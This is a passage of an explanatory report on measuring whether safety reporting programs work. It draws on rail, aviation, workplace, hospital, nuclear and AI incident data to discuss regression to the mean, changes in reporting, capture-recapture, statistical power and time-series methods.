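Safety inspections of American workplaces raise the same difficulty, because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, so comparing the two groups understates the benefit of inspections and can make them look useless or even harmful. Comparing each workplace with its own past overstates the benefit, because injuries tend to fall after the visit partly as a result of the original accident having been bad luck. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), standard comparison-group studies of inspections can be highly inaccurate even when they use matching or regression.

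California's workplace safety agency made a better study possible by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not receive one. Some workplaces in both groups had probably just had a bad year, but that did not make them more likely to be picked. Regression to the mean should therefore have affected both groups about equally, and any systematic difference should come from the inspections.

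Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries than the control group and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The study found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firms' survival. A 9 percent reduction is worthwhile, but regression to the mean alone can produce much larger falls, so the reduction would be almost impossible to see in a simple before-and-after comparison of workplaces chosen for their bad records.

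An agency can select sites at random and still send help only to places that need it. If a regulator can afford a reporting program at only ten of the forty most dangerous rail yards, it can choose the ten by lottery.

### When the old average no longer applies

These calculations assume that the underlying risk has stayed the same. But a disaster is also evidence about that risk, and may show that the industry was more dangerous than people believed. In that case, the accident rate may not return to its old average.

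Suppose experts initially think there is a 90 percent chance that an industry averages 4 accidents a year, and a 10 percent chance that new equipment or staff cuts have raised the average to 8. The industry then has 9 accidents in a year. That is about nine times as likely with an average of 8 as with an average of 4, so the probability of the higher average rises from 10 percent to about 51 percent. The experts should now expect about 6 accidents the next year, a fall of 33 percent. If they had been certain that the average was still 4, they would have expected a fall of 56 percent.

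If the average really has risen to 8 and a reporting program brings it down to 5, the program has prevented 3 accidents a year. An evaluator who assumes that accidents would have returned to 4 will conclude that the program did harm. Evaluators of an AI reporting system founded in response to the incidents of 2026 would face the same uncertainty, because that year could turn out to be unusually bad or typical of later years.

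Accident investigations can help here because they cover causes as well as counts. If investigators trace a derailment to an unlikely combination of events, a return to the old average is plausible. If they find a worn part that the rest of the fleet also has, they have much less reason to expect the rate to fall before someone replaces those parts.

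## How can events be counted when the program changes what gets reported?

The comparisons so far have assumed that the records count accidents in the same way before and after a program starts. A reporting program makes this doubtful, because one of its aims is to get people to report more. The number of events in the records depends on three things:

recorded events = true rate × exposure × reporting probability

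Exposure is again the amount of activity, and the reporting probability is the share of events that appear in the records being counted. Suppose a program cuts true events by 30 percent while exposure stays the same, and employees who used to report one event in ten now report three in ten.

| | True events | Reporting probability | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
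| With the program | 700 | 30% | 210 |

If the number of events on a railroad falls by 30% while the share reported triples, its records rise to 2.1 times their old level (0.7 × 3) even though it has become safer. With that increase in reporting, the records fall only if events fall by more than two-thirds.

A constant reporting probability, even a low one, does not distort a percentage change. If employees had kept reporting one event in ten, the records would have fallen from 100 to 70, matching the actual 30 percent drop in events.

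It often helps to know whether a program makes events more or less likely to be recorded. If a program can only have raised the probability that an event is reported, and the records still fall by 10 percent, true events must have fallen by at least 10 percent. If the records rise under the same program, true events may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. But some programs also remove events from the records, and then a fall in the records is not good evidence that true events fell.

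### Four ways in which the counting changes

| What changes | Example | Usual effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | An engineer admits to speeding because the railroad will no longer punish it | More events |
| Detection | New software finds two aircraft that came too close without anyone noticing | More events |
| Definition | "Near miss" now covers gaps of up to 500 feet, where it used to cover 100 | More events |
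| Reclassification | A manager relabels a controller's error as a pilot's error | Fewer events |

Reported counts can change because people become more or less willing to report, or because officials change the definition of an event. These problems have different remedies. Sensors help with the first because they record events whether or not anyone reports them. They don't help with the second, since their readings then have to be sorted by the new definition. Definitions can become narrower as well as broader, and narrowing them removes events from the records.

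### Switches, speeding and reports at the C3RS sites

The C3RS pilots increased some of the railroads' recorded counts and decreased others. At Site 1, Ranney and colleagues looked at a category of human-factor incidents made up mainly of run-through switches, in which a train passes over a switch set for the other track. This can damage the switch, and a later train may derail on it. The railroad recorded 0.3 incidents in this category a month until about the middle of the program and 2.8 a month after that, roughly nine times as many.

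Most of the ninefold increase was probably in recording. People at the site told the evaluators that C3RS had improved the tracking of run-through switches, and crews are very unlikely to have become that much more careless. In the same comparison, human-factor incidents cost 53 percent less per car moved. Better recording distorts cost less than it distorts a count, because a damaged switch that used to go unrecorded adds little to the total. But the fall in cost was not statistically significant, and the evaluators had left out one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million.

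Speeding, the most common subject of C3RS reports, shows the opposite problem. It would naturally be measured by counting decertifications, in which an engineer temporarily loses the right to drive trains. However, an engineer who reported a violation to C3RS was protected from decertification, so each report could lower the count by one even if everyone drove as fast as before. The 31 percent fall in decertifications at one pilot site therefore may not reflect a fall in speeding. Ranney and colleagues rejected decertifications as an outcome in their final report for this reason. They found no reliable substitute, so the program's effect on speeding is unknown.

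Aviation had the same problem decades earlier. When NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to punish people involved in a reported incident. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, cites figures that the FAA's head gave to Congress. In 1976 and 1977, the agency completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. Actions against airlines and their staff fell by 22 percent, although traffic grew. The lost cases were enough to explain a fall of about that size, but someone counting only enforcement actions might have concluded that pilots were breaking fewer rules.

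A compromise in 1979 made such counts more useful. The FAA could now complete its investigation and record a violation, but would waive the penalty for the person who had reported it. Other programs could do the same. A railroad, for example, could log each violation it finds and separately log whether it punished anyone, so that violations are still counted when employees are protected.

Some people use the number of reports itself as a measure of how well a program is doing. The C3RS sites suggest that this is a mistake:

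| Site | Reports per month per 100 eligible employees |
|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 |
| Site 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 |
| Site 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 |
| Site 4 | 3.10 |

Site 4 had more than three times the reporting rate of any other site and the weakest implementation. Its employees distrusted management, and some seem to have filed reports mainly to avoid discipline, with too little detail for the review team to find causes. Union members there did not help carry out corrective actions. The evaluators found no effect on derailments, and the site left the program after the pilot.

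Changes in reporting over time are also hard to interpret as changes in safety. Reporting fell at Site 1 around the time the railroad started another large safety program, and at Site 2 when staff changed at the third party that received the reports.

At the three sites with data, 910 of 1,630 reports (56 percent) described events that the railroads would not otherwise have known about. If the railroads had added these to the 720 they did know about, their count would have more than doubled, even though the number of events that actually happened was the same.

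### Near misses between aircraft

US aviation authorities have changed the incentives for reporting near mid-air collisions several times. Before 1968, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many incidents went unreported because the people involved feared punishment. The agency therefore granted immunity for a one-year study in 1968, and later extended it to the end of 1971 to measure the effects of changes it was making as a result of the study. The extension was sensible because withdrawing immunity while making those changes would have changed both the hazard and the reporting.

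The Federal Aviation Administration's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the immunity ended on 31 December 1971, though the agency still asked pilots to report. Neither notice gives the number of reports, so they show that the incentive changed twice but not how strongly pilots responded. Even with those numbers, comparing 1971 with 1972 would be a poor way to judge whether flying had become safer.

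An amnesty could measure how many incidents go unreported out of fear. Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, shows Norman Tebbit asking the government to suspend discipline for a trial period to find out how many near misses there really were. If reports rose sharply while the amount of flying stayed the same, the increase would show how many incidents pilots had been afraid to report. The minister refused, saying there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting, but such evidence seems hard to get without a trial.

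The NASA system offers some indirect evidence. Its designers expected 2,000 reports a year, but it received more than 5,000 with immunity in place. The comparison is only with a forecast, however, and the reports covered many kinds of hazard. The FAA's head complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, so some of the extra reports may have contained little about safety.

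Events can also disappear after someone has reported them. In 1981, the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then often cited falling numbers of near mid-air collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original field reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never reached the database. Officials entered a report only after an inspector had investigated it, and some reports were never investigated or never arrived at headquarters. The FAA later revised its figures:

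| | Original count | Revised count | Share in the original count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 60% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 51% |
| Change | +5% | +24% | |

Pilots' reports had risen by almost a quarter, but the database was losing more of them each year, so the official count hardly changed. The reporting probability therefore depends on how the office handles reports as well as on whether pilots submit them.

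From January 1985, the FAA logged every report when it arrived. Pilots filed 758 reports for that year, and the agency insisted that nobody should compare that total with earlier figures. Even a complete database would have been a limited measure of danger, because the FAA accepted any encounter that a pilot believed was a near miss, whatever the distance, and reports tended to rise with air traffic.

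Counts of reported events can still be useful for judging other safety measures. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes a fall in near misses after the FAA reorganised the airspace around Los Angeles. Reorganising airspace gives pilots no obvious reason to report less, whereas a reporting program is designed to change their reasons for reporting.

### Why recorded controller errors rose by half

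An operational error occurs when an air traffic controller lets two aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Recorded errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA had recently introduced the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which lets controllers report their own errors without punishment. The agency said the increase was mostly due to better reporting. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested this explanation and found it incomplete.

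The auditors looked at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic. These had used automatic detection for years, so a new willingness to report should have made little difference there. Yet their recorded errors rose from 353 to 489, or 39 percent. The auditors also found that 147 of the new "errors" were landings in Southern California. A waiver had allowed aircraft there to land closer together than normal. When a safety office revoked it, the FAA reclassified landings made under the waiver as errors. The total increase therefore breaks down like this:

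| Part of the increase | Errors |
|---|---|
| High-altitude centres with automatic detection | 136 |
| Southern California landings, reclassified | 147 |
| All other increases | 370 |
| Total | 653 |

The last 370 have a mixture of causes. Controllers may have become more willing to report, but investigators also had better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, and the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's misheard instruction. Some of the increase was probably real. If errors at airports and approach facilities had risen by the same 39 percent as at the centres, that would account for about 340 of the 370. There is no evidence that they did, but since a real rise could explain so much of the increase, it is hard to accept that it was mostly due to reporting.

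The following year's total was 1,895, after the FAA removed 157 events at Charlotte's airport, where aircraft had taken off and landed close to a disabled plane. Senior officials had decided that these were not runway incursions. Their decision made errors appear to have levelled off, when the total would otherwise have risen by another 9 percent. Earlier investigations at Dallas/Fort Worth had found that managers deliberately relabelled controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events".

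The FAA's new safety target was also sensitive to reporting, as is any measure that divides serious events by all reported events. The target was no more than 20 high-risk events per 1,000 recorded losses of separation, and the rate in 2011 was 24.5. If controllers had recorded a quarter more losses, and all the additional ones had been minor, the rate would have dropped to about 19.6 and the FAA would have met its target with no improvement in safety.

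### When the rules for recording injuries change

American employers keep logs of work injuries and illnesses under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and a national survey uses the logs to produce statistics. In the survey, reported injuries and illnesses fell 35.8 percent between 1992 and 2003, which Labor Department leaders cited as evidence of safer workplaces.

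Friedman and Forst (2007), in *The impact of OSHA recordkeeping regulation changes on occupational injury and illness*, found that reported injuries and illnesses fell faster after each of two rule changes. The annual decline was 0.5 percent before 1995, 3.1 percent from 1995 to 2000, and 8.3 percent from 2001 to 2003. The 1995 change affected how the government collected the data. The later change narrowed the definition of a recordable injury in most cases. It took effect in January 2002, but employers were already using it when they submitted their 2001 figures.

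If the 1992–1994 trend had continued, there would have been about 408,000 fewer cases by the end of the period. The survey showed 2.4 million fewer. Friedman and Forst attributed the difference, 83 percent of the decline, to the new rules. They found that employment, productivity, enforcement and sampling error did not explain the difference.

The timing makes it likely that the rules mattered a great deal, but the 83 percent figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on a trend fitted to only three years. If injuries had really been falling by 1.5 percent a year before 1995, the rules would account for only about half of the decline. The 83 percent would also include the effects of any other changes that began in the same years.

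The Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned in *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* that the logs reflect employers' understanding of which cases count, as well as the injuries themselves.

In Türkiye, a new safety law had the opposite effect. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* reports that recorded injuries had fallen to 627 per 100,000 workers by 2012, then rose to 2,864 by 2019. Work can hardly have become more than four times as dangerous in seven years, so better recording more plausibly explains most of the rise.

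### Measures that the program cannot change

An independent measure is a count of events obtained in a way the reporting program cannot change. Deaths are the usual choice because they are hard to hide. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, for 2024, from the trade magazine ISHN (2026).

| | Recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 private-industry workers | Deaths at work |
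|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 5.0 | 5,575 |
| 2013 | 3.3 | 4,585 |
| 2024 | 2.3 | 5,070 |

Both measures fell in the first decade. After 2013, the recorded injury rate fell by another 30 percent while deaths rose by 11 percent. Employment also grew, so the risk of dying at work probably changed little. Employers may have been leaving more injuries out of their logs, or workplaces may have become safer in ways that prevented cuts and strains but not deaths, many of which happen in road crashes. Trends in deaths are a reliable guide to trends in lesser injuries only if both have the same causes. Deaths are also rare, so a single site may have too few to analyse.

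Automatic detection produces more events to count, but people still decide what to do with the alerts. The FAA installed software at its airport and approach facilities to flag aircraft that came too close to each other. Its staff investigated only the cases in which the aircraft kept less than 70 percent of the required distance. Raising the threshold to 80 percent would have increased the count. Installing a detector at the same time as a reporting program also makes it impossible to compare the counts from before and after, because the detector finds events that nobody would have counted earlier. An evaluator needs the same detector running in both periods, or the raw sensor data from both, so that one version of the software can process all of it.

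Hospitals keep a record of every patient, so reviewers can also draw a random sample of records from before and after the program and look for harm using the same criteria. Ideally, the reviewers should not know which period a record comes from. This gives an estimate of the true rate of harm that does not depend on anyone filing a report. The fraction of these events that also appear in the reporting system gives the reporting probability.

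*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared several methods of detecting adverse events on 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Together the methods found 393 events. Reviewers who searched the records for clues, such as an order for an antidote, found 354 of them. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up 4. If staff report only about 1 percent of events, reporting one more in every hundred would double the number of reports.

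*Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan, Parry and colleagues, 2010) used record review to measure harm in a sample of 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. It found about 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant change over the six years. The state's hospitals had been unusually active in patient safety programs, so incident reports from those years could easily have risen or fallen for reasons unrelated to harm.

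Record review is slow and expensive, and reviewers can find only what staff wrote down. If a reporting program also encourages nurses to keep fuller notes, reviewers will find more harm afterwards even if no more occurred. This is less of a problem for events that reliably leave traces, such as a blood test result or a return to surgery. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harm, so it helps to have two people assess some of the records independently.

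Officials who change a definition can classify the same events under both the old and new rules for a year or more. Without the 147 reclassified landings, the 2010 total of controller errors would have been 1,740, and the increase would have been 41 percent instead of 53. American injury statistics are harder to adjust. Wiatrowski (2004), in *Occupational injury and illness*, warned that it was difficult to compare the series before and after the 2002 change. If a sample of employers kept both kinds of log for a year, their records would provide a conversion factor.

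### Estimating how many events nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. It uses two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many there were altogether. Suppose employees report 60 events, a separate review of records finds 80, and 24 events are on both lists. The employees reported 24 of the 80 events that the review found, or 30 percent. If they reported 30 percent of all events, the total must be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general:

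estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

The two lists together contain 116 different events, so the estimate implies that 84 events are on neither.

Rosenman and colleagues calculated in 2006 that the US national system missed 61 percent of work injuries and illnesses in Michigan, and capture-recapture raised the estimate to as much as 68 percent. Friedman (2007) pointed out in an online discussion that these figures concern the accuracy of the numbers, whereas Friedman's own study with Forst concerned the trend. A system that always missed 68 percent would still show the trend correctly. But when so many injuries are missed, the share that gets counted can change a lot. Michaels, a former head of OSHA, cites an official estimate that the national survey collects between 40 and 70 percent of workplace injuries. A move from the bottom of that range to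 the top would raise the count by 75 percent with no change in injuries.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because conspicuous events tend to end up on both. Suppose there are 100 serious events, each with an 80 percent chance of being on either list, and 100 minor ones, each with a 10 percent chance:

| | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | True total |
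|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Minor | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All events together | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 | 200 |

Analysing all the events together misses 75 of them. Separating serious from minor events solves the problem here, but only because severity alone makes the lists overlap. In practice, the lists may also overlap for reasons that nobody has recorded.

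Confidential programs can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. About half of the event reports in ATSAP described events that were missing from the FAA's official database. Assuming that the database missed half of all events, and therefore doubling the official count, could overestimate the total because controllers may have used ATSAP mainly for errors that their managers did not know about. The two lists would then overlap less than they would by chance. Some of the reports also described situations that the official count was never meant to include.

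A program can change how the lists overlap, which is a particular problem for an evaluation. If employees used to tell either their manager or nobody, and the program encourages them to tell both the manager and a third party, the overlap grows. The estimated total then falls even if the number of events stays the same.

The evaluator also has to recognise the same event on both lists. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched employers' reports to OSHA with records from Michigan's 134 hospitals, using the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury. Confidential programs remove most of these details before passing a report on. If this prevents the evaluator from matching events that are on both lists, the estimated total will be too high. The third party could avoid this by doing the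 matching itself before removing the names, and giving the evaluator only the number of events on each list and on both.

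## How many accidents does it take to detect an effect?

Even a perfectly accurate count of accidents may be too small to show whether a reporting program worked. Suppose a railroad averages 4 serious accidents a year and a program lowers the true rate by 30 percent, to 2.8. Chance alone often moves the yearly count by 2 in either direction, so it would take decades to be reasonably sure of detecting even an improvement this large.

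### Comparing two equal periods

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. In this model, the variance of a count equals its average, so a count with an average of *n* typically differs from that average by about √*n*. This difference is 10 percent of the average when the average is 100 accidents, and 50 percent when it is 4.

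To compare two periods with the same exposure, an evaluator divides the later count by the earlier one. The logarithm of this ratio is easier to work with because it is the difference between the logarithms of the two counts, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The logarithm of a count *n* has a variance of about 1/*n*. With *n*₁ accidents before the program and *n*₂ after it starts, this gives

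variance of the log ratio ≈ 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂

Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, use this approximation to work out how much data a study needs. The standard error is the square root of the variance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the two-sided 5 percent level). Planners usually also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. If *R* is the true later rate divided by the earlier one, then *n*₂ should be about *R* × *n*₁, and the requirement becomes

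*n*₁ = 2.8² × (1 + 1/*R*) ÷ (ln *R*)²

| True fall in accidents | Accidents needed before the program | Years needed at 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 373 |
| 20% | 350 | 88 |
| 30% | 150 | 37 |
| 50% | 50 | 12 |

The evaluator then needs the same number of years of data after the program starts. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as much data, or more.

A longer record from before the program gives only limited help. Even if the evaluator knew the earlier accident rate exactly, making the 1/*n*₁ term zero, detecting a 30 percent fall would still take about 22 years after the program started.

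Whether a study can detect an effect depends on the number of accidents in its data, so the rarer the outcome, the more sites or years it needs. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Intersection Conflict Warning Systems* (2016) includes a planning table for a study of road junctions. To detect a 20 percent fall in all crashes at two-lane junctions, the study needed 85 site-years of data from before the change, such as 17 junctions for five years. To detect the same fall in rear-end crashes, which were one-twelfth as common, it needed 1,017 site-years. Both figures correspond to about 280 crashes.

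### How small studies mislead

Suppose the railroad compares the five years before the program with the five years after it, instead of waiting for decades. It finds 20 accidents before and 14 after, a fall of 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 65 percent fall to a 39 percent rise, so the result is not statistically significant. This does not show that the program had no effect, because the data are also compatible with the program having halved accidents.

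If the true fall is 30 percent, a study of this size will usually miss it, because the effect is only about one standard error. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives the power in that case as 17 percent, so about five out of six such studies would find nothing significant. A non-significant result is good evidence against a large effect only when the confidence interval is narrow. With 2,000 accidents in each period, for example, the interval would run from about a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise.

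The few small studies that find a significant fall in accidents tend to exaggerate it. With 20 accidents before the program, the later count must be 9 or lower to be significant, so every significant fall is at least 55 percent, even though the true fall is 30 percent. Gelman and Carlin calculate that significant results overstate the effect by about 12 percent on average when power is 80 percent. At 17 percent power, the same calculation gives significant results that average about 2.5 times the true effect. Companies and regulators are more likely to publicise a pilot site with a large, significant improvement than one without, so sites that copy a publicised pilot will probably benefit less than it appeared to.

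### An accident-free decade

Some disasters are so rare that none occur in the years after a program starts. If the expected number is λ, the Poisson chance of seeing none is e^−λ, which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3. This gives the "rule of three," which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate at about 3/*n* after *n* years without an accident. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

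Ten accident-free years are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 accidents a year. If the expected rate before the program was 0.2 a year, or 2 a decade, the industry would have a 13.5 percent chance of an accident-free decade even if the program had no effect. If the program halved the rate, the chance would be 37 percent, only 2.7 times as high. Without any improvement, the chance of an accident-free run would not fall to 5 percent until the run reached 15 years.

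Waymo (2026) reports that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its driverless taxis covered in Atlanta. The taxis had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 30 percent chance of the same result. Over 220 million miles in all five areas where Waymo makes this comparison, its taxis had about 3 such crashes where about 50 would have been expected, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. Even that many miles are too few for a useful test of fatal crashes alone, so Waymo does not report them separately.

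People sometimes mistake the rule's upper limit for an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. The limit is high only because few patients had received the new agent, so it doesn't show that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments.

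### Accidents that come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that accidents are independent, but an ice storm can derail three trains in one night. Such clusters make accident counts overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than the model predicts. The dispersion factor is the variance of the counts divided by their average, and it equals 1 for Poisson counts. Evaluators have to multiply the numbers of accidents in the first table by this factor. If accidents always came in threes, it would be 3, and detecting a 30 percent fall would take 450 accidents beforehand instead of 150.

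AI incidents could be much more clustered than this because so many people use the same models. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how a faulty model update or a newly discovered exploit could affect all of a company's users at once, and notes that no suitable loss data exist for estimating how strongly such losses are linked. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a case in which one AI agent disrupts a software service and every firm that relies on the service loses income. If one fault harms 1,000 users, a database might record 1,000 incidents, but those records would provide little more evidence of how often faults occur than a single record would. Counting faults instead of affected users would bring the data closer to the Poisson model, but a fault that harmed 1,000 people would then count the same as one that harmed two.

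Overdispersion also arises when the underlying rate changes from year to year, for example with the weather. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 20 percent. At a railroad with 4 accidents a year, they raise the variance only from 4 to 4.64. In a national system with 400 accidents a year, they raise it from 400 to 6,800, a dispersion factor of 17. Adding sites does not average out a shock that affects all of them, so the evaluator needs more years of data. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV lists the negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation, among the typical tools for analysing accident counts.

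### When one disaster outweighs all other accidents

Counting accidents gives a minor derailment the same weight as a catastrophe. Weighting each accident by the harm it caused seems fairer, but it makes the results much less stable. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for almost 60 percent of the total. By this measure, a worldwide reporting program with no effect would have appeared to make safety much worse if it began in 2010, and much better if it began in 2012.

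Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. In the nuclear data since 1980, raising the cost threshold tenfold reduced the number of accidents above it by a factor of only about 3.5. If that pattern continued without limit, the average cost would be infinite. Real damage has some upper limit, but within the range where the pattern holds, the average does not stabilize as accidents accumulate. Ten times as many accidents would typically raise it more than sixfold.

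The frequency and severity of accidents can also move in opposite directions. Wheatley and colleagues found that nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer per reactor. Their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, perhaps partly because the industry reported more small accidents. But the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, so extreme losses made up more of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that something similar may be happening in AI, where incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses grow.

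Evaluators can stabilise a measure of harm by capping or excluding the largest losses, as the C3RS evaluators did with a derailment that cost over $2 million. The measure then cannot show whether the program prevents catastrophes. Severity scales can also understate the largest accidents. The international scale for nuclear accidents stops at 7, but Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to be consistent with its cost. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses only the order of the 1-to-5 severity ratings in MIT's AI Incident Tracker, since a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Averaging the ratings would assume equal steps between them, so it is safer to report how many incidents received each rating.

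Another approach is to learn about catastrophes from smaller events. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) does this for cyber losses by assuming that small and large incidents follow the same distribution. Large incidents alone are too few to test this assumption properly. Nuclear accidents give reason for caution, because the very largest were worse than the pattern of the others would predict.

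### Ways to get more data

Pooling sites is the most direct way to get enough accidents. Twenty-five railroads with 4 accidents a year each would together have 100 a year, enough to detect a 30 percent fall with 18 months of data each from before and after the program starts. But the average could hide a site where the program failed, such as C3RS Site 4. Pooling countries adds more accidents, but countries often define and record them differently. There are few AI developers to pool.

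Another problem with longer follow-up is that the technology changes. A railroad will replace much of its equipment in 37 years, and AI developers replace their models far sooner. Waymo combines the miles driven with all its software releases because splitting them up would lower the power of the analysis, so the result describes a mixture of versions, including some no longer in use. Some nuclear experts argue that accident statistics cannot measure the current risk at all, because the industry changes its plants after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem and still find stable patterns in their losses. That seems reasonable for an industry as a whole, but it is less helpful for judging whether one particular change worked.

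Evaluators can also count a broader outcome, such as all accidents instead of only fatal ones, or use near misses and other precursors as substitutes. A broader outcome can make the effect harder to detect if it includes many accidents that the program could not prevent. Suppose a program halves accidents caused by human error, which make up a quarter of the total. Detecting that fall takes about 50 human-error accidents before the program starts. Total accidents fall by only 12.5 percent, and detecting that takes about 940 accidents before the program starts, which is nineteen times as many, although there are only four times as many to count.

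### Updating a prior with very little data

Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior, meaning what people believed beforehand. Hauer's method for telling dangerous sites from unlucky ones bases its prior on data from similar sites. The same reasoning can show how much a decade without accidents should change someone's mind about a program.

Suppose a regulator of the industry that expected 0.2 accidents a year initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the program does nothing, a 30 percent chance that it cuts accidents by a quarter, and a 20 percent chance that it halves them. After a decade without accidents, the regulator updates these probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance of an accident-free decade in that case, then dividing each product by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

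| Effect of the program | Prior probability | Chance of no accidents in ten years | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 33% |
| Accidents fall by 25% | 30% | 22.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| Accidents fall by 50% | 20% | 36.8% | 7.4% | 35% |

After ten years without an accident, the probability that the program has some benefit rises only from 50 to 67 percent. With one accident during the decade, it would have risen to 56 percent. A sceptic who began with a 90 percent probability of no effect, 7 percent for the smaller benefit and 3 percent for the larger one would still put the probability of no effect at 82 percent after ten years without an accident.

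With so little data, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues found that priors meant to express ignorance gave 95 percent upper limits from almost zero to 1.8 percent. A prior based on the old agent's risk gave a limit of 0.11 percent. Evaluators should explain where their prior comes from and show the results for several others, including a sceptical one.

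*Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012) found that full Bayesian models need about the same sample sizes as conventional methods. But a regulator who has to decide after ten years whether to keep a program can weigh a probability of 67 percent, along with the program's cost and the harm an accident would do, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

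## What can one series of counts before and after the start show?

Comparing one total from before a program with one total from after it ignores the order in which the accidents happened. Monthly counts also show whether accidents were already becoming rarer and whether the rate changed when the program began. An interrupted time series design projects the trend from before the start and compares it with what happened afterwards. The projection estimates what would have happened without the program, so the design does not need a comparison group, but any error in the projection carries over to the estimated effect. Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, call this design the strongest way to study effects over time when nobody has assigned the program at random.

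### A model with a jump and a bend

Segmented regression fits one trend before the program and lets both the level and the slope change when it starts. For accident counts, the model is

ln E[Y_t] = ln(exposure_t) + b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t

E[Y_t] is the expected number of accidents in month *t*, and T0 is the month in which the program starts. D_t is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The term ln(exposure_t) makes expected accidents proportional to activity, so twice as many train-miles should mean twice as many accidents. Because the model adds logarithms, the other terms multiply the accident rate:

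| Term | What it describes | Value in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | The rate at month 0 | ln 10 = 2.303, or 10 accidents per million train-miles |
| b1 | The trend before the program | ln 0.99 = −0.010, a fall of 1% a month |
| b2 | The change in level at the start | ln 0.80 = −0.223, a sudden drop of 20% |
| b3 | The change in slope after the start | ln 0.98 = −0.020, a further fall of 2% a month |

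If the program starts in month 24, these values give the following accident rates:

| | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (the projection) | 7.86 | 6.96 | 6.17 |
| Level change only | 6.29 | 5.57 | 4.94 |
| Slope change only | 7.86 | 5.46 | 3.80 |
| Both | 6.29 | 4.37 | 3.04 |

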